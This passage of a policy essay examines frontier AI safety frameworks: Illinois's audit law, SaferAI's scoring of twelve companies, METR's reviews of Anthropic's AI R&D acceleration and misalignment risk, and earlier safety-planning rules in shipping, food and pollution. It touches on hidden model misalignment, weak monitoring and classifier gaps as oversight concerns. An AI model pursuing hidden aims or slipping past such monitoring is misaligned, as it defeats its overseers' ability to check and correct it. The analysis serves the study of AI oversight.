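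Larkfield's rival, with its "appropriate safeguards", would probably pass the audit. Gallagher's objection that audits do not fix vague frameworks therefore applies fully to Illinois, and the word "approaches" makes it easier to keep a framework vague. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move to independent verification, which is true of the company's conduct, but no independent party checks whether its standards are high enough.

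The auditor has a little more room than this suggests. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. An auditor could criticise Larkfield if its head of safety had formal authority to refuse a release but executives routinely ignored the refusal. The same section repeats California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, so an auditor could report that a company had misdescribed how it applies a separate voluntary policy.

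In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal records to find out whether the company believed, before the release, that its extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. It would have been harder for the auditor to determine whether the model had such autonomy, since the act gives auditors access to "materials" and does not mention access to the model itself.

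Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections of the act, so they fall outside the audit.

### Who may audit, and who reads the report

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The report must name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature.

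The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The act does not require it to change auditors periodically, and the state does not license or approve auditors. It is unclear whether "financial interest" covers other paid work, such as advising the company on how to write the framework that the auditor later checks. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial accounting. No expert body has written such standards for AI safety, so the first auditors will largely have to choose their own methods.

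The auditor works from unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The company keeps the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The public receives a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

The Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the act, can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact their copy too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps in an investigation. A company that has signed the EU's Code routinely gives the AI Office its full framework, whereas in Illinois the only outsider sure to see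 everything relevant is a firm the company has hired.

### Objections to the audit

Liability is a concern for both the company and the auditor. If an auditor finds a material deviation, the company must publish that finding, which gives the Attorney General much of what a case would need. The fines are the same as in New York. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but it does not affect other law, so someone injured by a model could presumably cite a critical audit in an ordinary negligence case. A company that foresees this has one more reason to promise little in its framework. But it could also use a clean audit in its defence, and without any audit an injured person might never learn that the company broke its own rules.

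The lead auditor signs a certificate for a company whose worst failure could kill thousands of people, and the act does not protect the auditor from lawsuits. Some firms may refuse the work or charge heavily for it. But the auditor certifies only that the company substantially complied with its obligations, which is much easier to defend in court than a claim that its models are safe.

There may also be too few auditors. The audit ecosystem that the law needs "doesn't yet exist at scale", according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. The EU's Code lets a developer proceed without outside model testing if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Illinois has no such exception, so a company without an auditor would be in breach.

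The shortage is probably manageable. The audit duty begins almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the act. Brookings estimated that California's law covers five to eight companies, and Illinois uses the same thresholds. An accounting or law firm could hire the necessary specialists, and checking whether a company followed its own rules requires less specialized expertise than testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

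The small market also puts pressure on auditors to please their clients. A specialist auditor with five to eight possible clients can hardly afford to lose one, and each client can pick a new auditor every year. Rules against conditional payment do not remove that pressure. A state could reduce it by assigning auditors or fixing their terms for several years, but Illinois has done neither.

The objection about cost is partly about duplication, but the three state laws hardly conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and a White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, describes the three as using "the same core regulatory template", and a framework detailed enough for New York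 should satisfy the other two states. Companies will have to register twice, pay towards two offices and report incidents to three states, but these are small burdens for a business with over $500 million in revenue. The audit is probably the largest new expense. If it cost $2 million, for illustration, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company at the threshold and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

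Illinois has also planned for a federal law that might end this duplication. A developer can comply with the state's act by following a federal standard that the emergency agency has approved as equivalent, but only if that standard requires comparable independent audits. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reports.

Neither state recognises foreign rules in this way. Under a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315 has no such clause, so a developer that follows the EU's more detailed Code must still hire an auditor for Illinois.

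## What outsiders can check in a published framework

The first Illinois audits may not appear before 2029. Until then, most people outside a company can check its framework only by reading it and comparing it with whatever else the company publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an unusually detailed review by the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gives reasons for each of the 780 scores.

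The criteria come from older high-risk industries. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it takes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if its approach is exemplary. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and divided them into four parts that count equally.

Every company did badly by this standard. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24% and Meta with 21%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. They also calculated that a company matching the highest score achieved on each criterion would get 54%.

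| Part | What it covers | Lowest and highest score | Median | Peers' best work combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for, and how they could lead to harm | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which results trigger action | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
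| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where each company has borrowed something different from banks and other established industries. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has a group that advises its leaders on test results, Anthropic has an executive in charge of its policy, and Naver gives the final decision to its board or a risk committee. Each of these arrangements scored 75% or 90%, but few companies had more than one of them.

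Copying one another's best passages would help companies much less with risk analysis. A framework that combined those passages would score only 39%, because almost no company has written down what level of risk it considers too high.

The 54% figure is useful for drafting a legal minimum because a law could demand three times the current median and still require only what at least one company has already published. However, nobody has shown that the best passages from twelve companies would work together as one policy.

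### How Meta scored 75% and Google DeepMind 10%

One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every kind of risk it covers. A description in words is enough, such as a scenario the company would not allow.

Meta scored 75%, the highest mark. Its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area, including "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams" for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It wrote that its critical capability levels correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened" or "severe". For its levels on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, it added that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

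After a wave of AI-assisted fraud, a reader could therefore ask whether Meta had allowed an outcome it had promised to prevent. To ask the same of Google DeepMind, the reader would first have to guess what the company meant by severe harm in its framework. The fictional Larkfield would probably score close to zero, because its twofold test result determines when it acts but not how much harm it would accept.

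One criterion requires a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, and no company scored more than 10% on it. Meta did not state how likely its catastrophic outcomes would have to be before it stopped. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. Two companies could both publish that definition even if one accepted a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 5,000 people and the other accepted a one-in-a-million yearly chance. The first would be accepting 50 expected deaths a year and the second 0.005.

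The frameworks also set no measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a filter. Larkfield's rule that testers must fail for 200 hours is more exact than any safeguard standard the researchers found.

### Discretionary wording and weaker revisions

Outsiders can hardly show that a company has broken a promise that lets the company decide whether to act. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". G42 would seek outside advice on its safeguards "as deemed appropriate", and Google DeepMind listed measures that its response to a dangerous capability "may include". SaferAI scored "we may" lower than "we will", and some companies lost many points as a result.

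Some discretion is sensible because nobody knows exactly which safeguards a future model will need. Clauses that tie a company's standards to its competitors' are harder to defend. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause.

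Suppose Larkfield and all its rivals adopt such clauses, and one rival releases a dangerous model with a weak filter. Larkfield drops its 200-hour rule, since criminals can already use the rival's model. A third company then cites both and drops its own filter. Each company after the first has followed its framework, but protection has weakened at every step.

A company can also change the commitments in its framework. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. In August, xAI published its final framework, which omitted the thresholds. Outsiders could establish all of this from published texts and test results, but they could not tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them or because the company thought they were badly designed.

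Like Zhu, SaferAI found other revisions that had weakened commitments and saw no clear justification for them. California now requires companies to give reasons for material changes.

The scores also go out of date quickly when developers revise their frameworks. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which ranked first overall and shared the top score of 50% for its commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one that omits the commitment.

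### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored only what companies had written in their frameworks. A careful company that publishes little would score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. SaferAI also did not judge whether a threshold was any good, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

Ratings can change a lot when they include evidence beyond the published framework. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also counted evidence such as model reports and safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both ratings can be right, because Meta could describe unacceptable outcomes more clearly than Google DeepMind and still do less to prevent them.

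Finding out what a company does requires access to the company. Anthropic's policy at the time provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion. In 2026, Anthropic nevertheless let METR examine one of its most important thresholds, so that threshold can be studied from both outside and inside the company.

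### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for AI that causes "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has developed tests or safeguards for them. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such acceleration. In 2026, Anthropic compared its own progress with a twofold speed-up.

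OpenAI set one of its thresholds for self-improvement much higher. Reaching it required producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Because both companies publish their frameworks, anyone can see that a doubling in the pace of progress would matter under the other company's policy but fall well short of this OpenAI threshold.

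Anthropic issues periodic risk reports on its thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

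METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It also had evidence from outside the report. METR's own later tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any of them.

The second report was published on 14 August and is 186 pages long. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy since February. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of the report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

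Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

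Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was consistent with its best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. California's ban on misleading statements, which has a good-faith exemption, would probably be hard to apply here.

### What METR concluded on 5 November

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on computing power, staffing, AI use and test scores, including the scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive the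 unreleased models to test.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main numerical evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

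That number is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because the interval covers only errors in the models' individual scores. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Progress at Anthropic had also been rather slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger.

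METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, although Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

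If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. Progress would then meet the threshold if the rule counts all acceleration, but fall just short if it counts only AI's contribution.

In a separate review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a month before Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a factor of two.

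### The redactions

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

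Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the details. A detailed account of how a leading company doubled its pace would be valuable to every competitor, and spreading it could worsen the risk that the threshold is meant to catch. But withholding it also means that the more a threshold concerns the company's own research methods, the less evidence the public is likely to see.

The redactions covered some of the most important questions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for the future than the estimate of two. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

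METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

Careful readers could have learned a good deal from published model reports, without METR's assessment. Mowshowitz notes that the report for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before that assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that a later report for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. But the released models alone were consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

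### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 2 November. Within days of METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared it with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

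The policy allows that reasoning because an expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold. The reasoning also let Anthropic concede that the threshold had been met without conceding that it had been wrong in August. METR's evidence suggests that the observed speed-up may also have been enough, possibly since July. Outsiders cannot settle this because it depends on the redacted data and on how much of the acceleration Anthropic should attribute to AI.

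Investors received a plainer statement than readers of the risk report did. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, which gives the company a stronger reason to be candid than anything in a voluntary safety policy.

Crossing the threshold had few automatic consequences. Anthropic was no longer committed to pausing when it met one. The legal duty to follow a published framework may not apply either, since the threshold is part of the company's voluntary policy. The public did get a clear warning, which gave critics a basis for asking for more. Mowshowitz, for example, endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence.

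### METR's review of misalignment

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging whether a model has hidden aims. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the August report. The company argued, among other things, that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

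In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

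Their agreement therefore won't hold for long. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, the part of the argument that relies on limited capability will fail first. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The review was light and relied solely on the internal version of the risk report, but examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions in November, by contrast, mostly hid evidence about the pace of research.

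Anthropic also had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work. But if no review had been published, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had blocked one or nobody had written one. The reviewers expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

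Anthropic disclosed some failures that neither a framework nor an outside test would have shown. According to ai.rud.is, the company admitted in the August report that its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. It revised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

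### Public documents and privileged access

| Question | What public documents established | What privileged access added |
|---|---|---|
| What has the company promised, and has it weakened the promise? | Most of the answer, if a reader compares versions | The reasons for a change, if the company recorded them |
| How close was Anthropic to a factor of two in August? | "Not yet" there | A central estimate just below two, and an indicator at 1.97 |
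| Had progress become faster for good? | A single jump was also consistent with the released models | Scores of unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible |
| How much of the acceleration came from AI? | Very little | METR's uncertain guess of 80% |
| How well did Anthropic monitor its models? | An impression that was too favourable | Examples that revealed weaker monitoring |

Most of what METR achieved still depended on publication. Because Anthropic had published a threshold, Cotra could compare METR's estimate with it, and anyone could ask the company whether it had crossed the threshold. METR's figure would have been much easier to dismiss if the framework had committed Anthropic only to watching for "meaningful" acceleration.

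But outsiders could not get the measurement from the published threshold, and METR could make one only because Anthropic gave it access. The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models without a developer's permission. A researcher in California who doubts a company's figures has no comparable right, however clear the company's framework is.

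## Earlier laws that made companies write their own safety plans

METR's difficulty at Anthropic was that a company knows far more about its own risks than the people checking it. Governments had already met this problem in meat plants, chemical works and ships, and one response was to make each firm write its own safety plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this management-based regulation and contrast it with two more familiar kinds of rule. For the fictional Larkfield, a technology rule would prescribe a particular filter, and a performance rule would cap how often users get dangerous answers past it. A management rule would make Larkfield identify its own dangers and write down what it will do about them.

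Laws that make companies write their own safety plans are management rules. They require only a way of working towards a result, while a performance rule requires the result itself. People often call these laws "performance-based", which The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes as a mistake.

The food industry's version closely resembles an if-then commitment. Since the late 1990s, US meat and poultry plants have had to find each point in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit at that point (such as a minimum cooking temperature), and plan what to do if they miss it. The plant chooses the limit, much as an AI developer chooses its risk threshold.

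### When a planning duty should work

Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to be the best choice when no single prescribed method would suit all firms, because the firms differ or their technology changes quickly, and the government cannot cheaply measure the result it wants. Even then, the approach succeeds only if the regulator can check the planning, the follow-through or both, and can penalise failures.

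Frontier AI meets the first condition mainly because it changes so fast. The few companies that California's law covers build broadly similar systems, but a method that legislators prescribed today could be obsolete within a year. Frontier AI meets the second condition because regulators can hardly measure safety by counting catastrophes when none have happened. It is much more doubtful that regulators can check the companies' work.

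Checking matters because a firm may prefer not to look for safety measures it would be forced to pay for. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that saves it $1 million, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the plan will reveal a safety measure that costs $2 million, and the government would force the firm to carry it out, the expected gain becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000. The firm would then rather not plan.

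A duty to follow a plan can therefore discourage companies from looking for problems, unless the law also requires a proper search and someone can tell how thorough it was. Critics of California's law worry that companies will promise less. In this example the firm also learns less, so it could miss a danger it would otherwise have found.

Coglianese and Lazer sort the possibilities by what already pays for the firm:

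| Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with the planning open to inspection |
| No | No | Both |

They think the situation in the last row is probably the most common. AI developers belong in one of the bottom two rows, at least for their most costly commitments. Several wrote frameworks before any law required one, but holding back a finished model is expensive and most of the benefit goes to other people. A regulator of such firms needs to see the data behind a plan, judge whether the plan fits the data, and check what the firm then does.

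Regulators can also require companies to get their plans approved in advance. Canada did this for fish processors, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had fewer resources, looked at plans only when it inspected processors. Of two American rules on chemical accidents, one covers more than 15,000 sites and the other more than 25,000, far too many for an agency to read every plan in advance. There are few enough frontier AI developers that a regulator could read all their plans, but hiring people who can judge them would be harder.

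### How the shipping code became binding

The closest international precedent is the International Safety Management Code for ships. In 1987, the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry blamed the company's managers as well as the crew, and governments began to look for rules that would also apply to managers ashore.

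Under the Code, the company that operates a ship writes its own safety management system, which covers matters such as who has authority on board, how the crew handles emergencies and how it reports accidents. The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, then certifies both the company and the ship. It can leave certification to an organisation it recognises or ask another government to do it, according to IAPH's *International Safety Management*, a summary by the world ports' association. The recognised organisation is usually a classification society, a private body that shipowners pay for inspections, so shipping has long had the conflict of interest that Illinois's AI auditors will face.

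Shipowners can also choose which country's flag to fly, and a lenient country could attract business by certifying almost anything. Inspectors in foreign ports can detain any ship that lacks valid certificates, so a company gains little from a flag state that ignores the Code. Inspectors have a harder time catching a flag state that certifies poor systems, because its ships have valid certificates.

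The International Safety Management (ISM) Code began as voluntary guidelines, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted in 1989 and revised two years later. The IMO adopted the Code itself in 1993, according to its *Safety management and safety culture*. In 1994, governments added a chapter to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, that made the Code compulsory from 1 July 1998, starting with passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers. The requirement was extended to container ships, other cargo ships and mobile drilling units on 1 July 2002, and from then on the Code applied to all but the smallest ships trading internationally, according to Marine Link's *ISM Code Enters Second Phase of Implementation* (2002).

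The European Union acted sooner, requiring passenger ferries with vehicle decks to comply from 1 July 1996 if they ran a regular service to or from an EU port.

*Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* (Sharma, 2025) describes how negotiations at the IMO began cautiously and later moved towards agreement that the rules had to be mandatory, with verifiable evidence and enforcement. Britain and the Nordic countries played a prominent part.

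Shipping took nine years to get from guidelines to a binding rule and thirteen to cover nearly the whole fleet. At the same pace, counting from the Seoul commitments of 2024, safety frameworks would become binding in 2033 and cover nearly all frontier AI developers in 2037. But governments only had to add a chapter to SOLAS, an existing shipping treaty, and AI has no such treaty to amend. Governments then applied the International Safety Management Code through national law. Under Ireland's *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management) Regulations, 1998*, for instance, whoever has taken over running a ship from its owner counts as the responsible company.

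### Accidents and compliance on paper

It is hard to tell whether the Code made ships safer. The US National Academies pointed out in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries that a rule's effect is inherently hard to assess when the rule exists mainly to prevent catastrophes that are already rare. Ships and navigation equipment also improved during the same years, so a fall in accidents would not by itself prove that the Code worked. Tankers had to comply four years before container ships, but this allows only a rough comparison, because the two kinds of ship have different accidents and some owners probably prepared early.

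Evidence from factories gives some reason for caution. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) cites a study of British sites that had adopted environmental management systems, which are written procedures for controlling a site's effects on its surroundings. These sites kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without such systems, but had no fewer accidents. However, no law required the firms to adopt these systems, and other studies that Coglianese and Nash review found lower pollution.

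The best-documented case of compliance on paper comes from food safety, where Coglianese and Lazer review the government's own audits. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the firm's records. Three years after the rule requiring safety plans took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

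The Department of Agriculture had far more inspectors and kept a continuous presence in every meat and poultry plant. Its inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but they generally did not know enough about microbes to judge whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. The 47 plants were fewer than 1% of those it oversaw and may not have been typical. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected that reviewing all the plans would take up to five more years.

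Firms may also have left hazards out deliberately, since they had little to gain from writing down a danger that inspectors were unlikely to spot and that would be expensive to fix. Yet those hidden dangers are the reason for asking firms to write the plans themselves.

Food still became safer. Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Perhaps even a poor plan makes a plant more careful about hygiene. But the figures only compare before and after, and the department also ran its own tests for Salmonella and E. coli against fixed limits, which may explain some of the improvement.

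The evidence on chemical accidents has the same problem. The industry's damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal planning rules dates only from 1992, halfway through that period.

### Plans to reduce toxic chemicals

Planning laws are much easier to evaluate when the harm can be measured in pounds of chemicals. Large American factories already had to report their toxic releases every year, and fourteen states also required plants to plan how to reduce them.

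Massachusetts passed its law in 1989. Residents of Woburn had blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia, and campaigners seemed likely to win a ban or gradual phase-out of many chemicals. Industry negotiated a planning law instead, and the legislature approved it unanimously. In New York's AI law, lawmakers similarly replaced a ban on dangerous releases with a duty to follow a framework.

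A Massachusetts plant has to trace how it uses toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The plan stays confidential, and the plant does not have to carry it out. Legislators expected many of the changes that plants identified to save money. In one survey, about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

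Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether such laws worked, using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants inside and outside the fourteen states. She controlled for differences between the plants, other regulation and residents' environmental preferences. Stavins and Miller write in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the research project behind the study, that plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants did. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

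This is much stronger evidence than the figures for food because it includes a comparison with other states. Massachusetts, for example, credited its law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many New England states also did better than the national average, including some without a comparable programme.

The project's final report does not break down the overall 30% figure by years since a law passed. The effect may well have faded. If plans mainly uncover changes that save money, a plant will make the most profitable ones first and find less in each later round.

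The figure also doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of publicity. All fourteen states made plants file public progress reports, so neighbours and competitors could compare plants even where the plans themselves were secret. Some of the improvement may have come from embarrassment over these reports rather than from planning.

Part of the decline in reported pollution may not have been real, either. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. A plant might release 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year, then release 495 pounds of one the next year while its use of the other drops just below the reporting limit. Its reported releases would fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, although the true total could still be about 995. Stavins and Miller report that this effect may account for up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts. The effect would inflate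 Bennear's result only if plants under planning laws dropped below the limit more often than other plants.

In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced releases by 11% to 15%, a smaller effect than Bennear found. These programmes consisted of technical advice, education, grants, awards, fees and penalties for not reporting, so the study does not directly test Bennear's result. Bui and Kapon also found that fees and penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

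### How far the comparison with AI goes

Shipping shows that many governments can agree to make companies write safety plans and can apply the duty almost everywhere. It is weaker evidence for requiring publication, because the Code relies on certifiers and inspectors to check a company's safety system, which the company does not have to publish. In California, anyone can read a developer's framework, but the state has no routine power to inspect the company. Massachusetts kept plans confidential but published progress. None of these older laws tested whether publishing a plan can replace inspection.

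Shipping inspectors also knew from decades of accidents how ships catch fire, run aground and capsize, so they could check whether a company's procedures dealt with the usual causes. Someone certifying Larkfield's framework could check that it existed and that staff followed it, but would have no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to show whether a twofold trigger is too high. Even the meat inspectors had more to go on, since scientists at least knew which bacteria to look for.

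The National Academies found that regulators in older industries tend to combine management rules with narrower rules on particular sources of risk. A ship with an excellent safety system, for example, must still carry lifeboats. The American AI laws set few such requirements for the models themselves, so AI safety depends more on a developer's framework than ship safety depends on a ship's safety system.

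AI regulation has no exact equivalent of a port either, because a developer can offer a model over the internet from another country, whereas a ship has to dock somewhere. The closest equivalent is the EU's power to restrict a model's access to its market, which the AI Office could use against a foreign developer much as port authorities can detain a foreign ship.

AI regulators could gain some of the missing experience from incidents that fall short of catastrophe, but the American laws' definitions are so narrow that developers will have to report few of them.

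## China, South Korea and proposals for national and international rules

The shipping code covers nearly every large merchant ship that trades internationally. So far, only three US states require frontier AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the EU has a conditional version of this requirement. China and South Korea also regulate advanced AI, and five of the companies that joined the Seoul commitments are based in those two countries, but neither requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

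### China checks models before release

The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were still missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025, and it is unclear whether any of them has published one since.

Under China's Interim Measures of August 2023, described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, companies that offer the public a generative model able to influence public opinion must instead register it and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate and respects individual rights. A recommended national standard from April 2025 adds test criteria for 31 kinds of risk, from content safety to the reliability of the service.

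The fictional Larkfield would therefore need official clearance to release its model in China, which no US state requires. But it could probably get clearance without testing whether the model helps amateurs make biological weapons, and it would not have to publish a threshold that others could hold it to.

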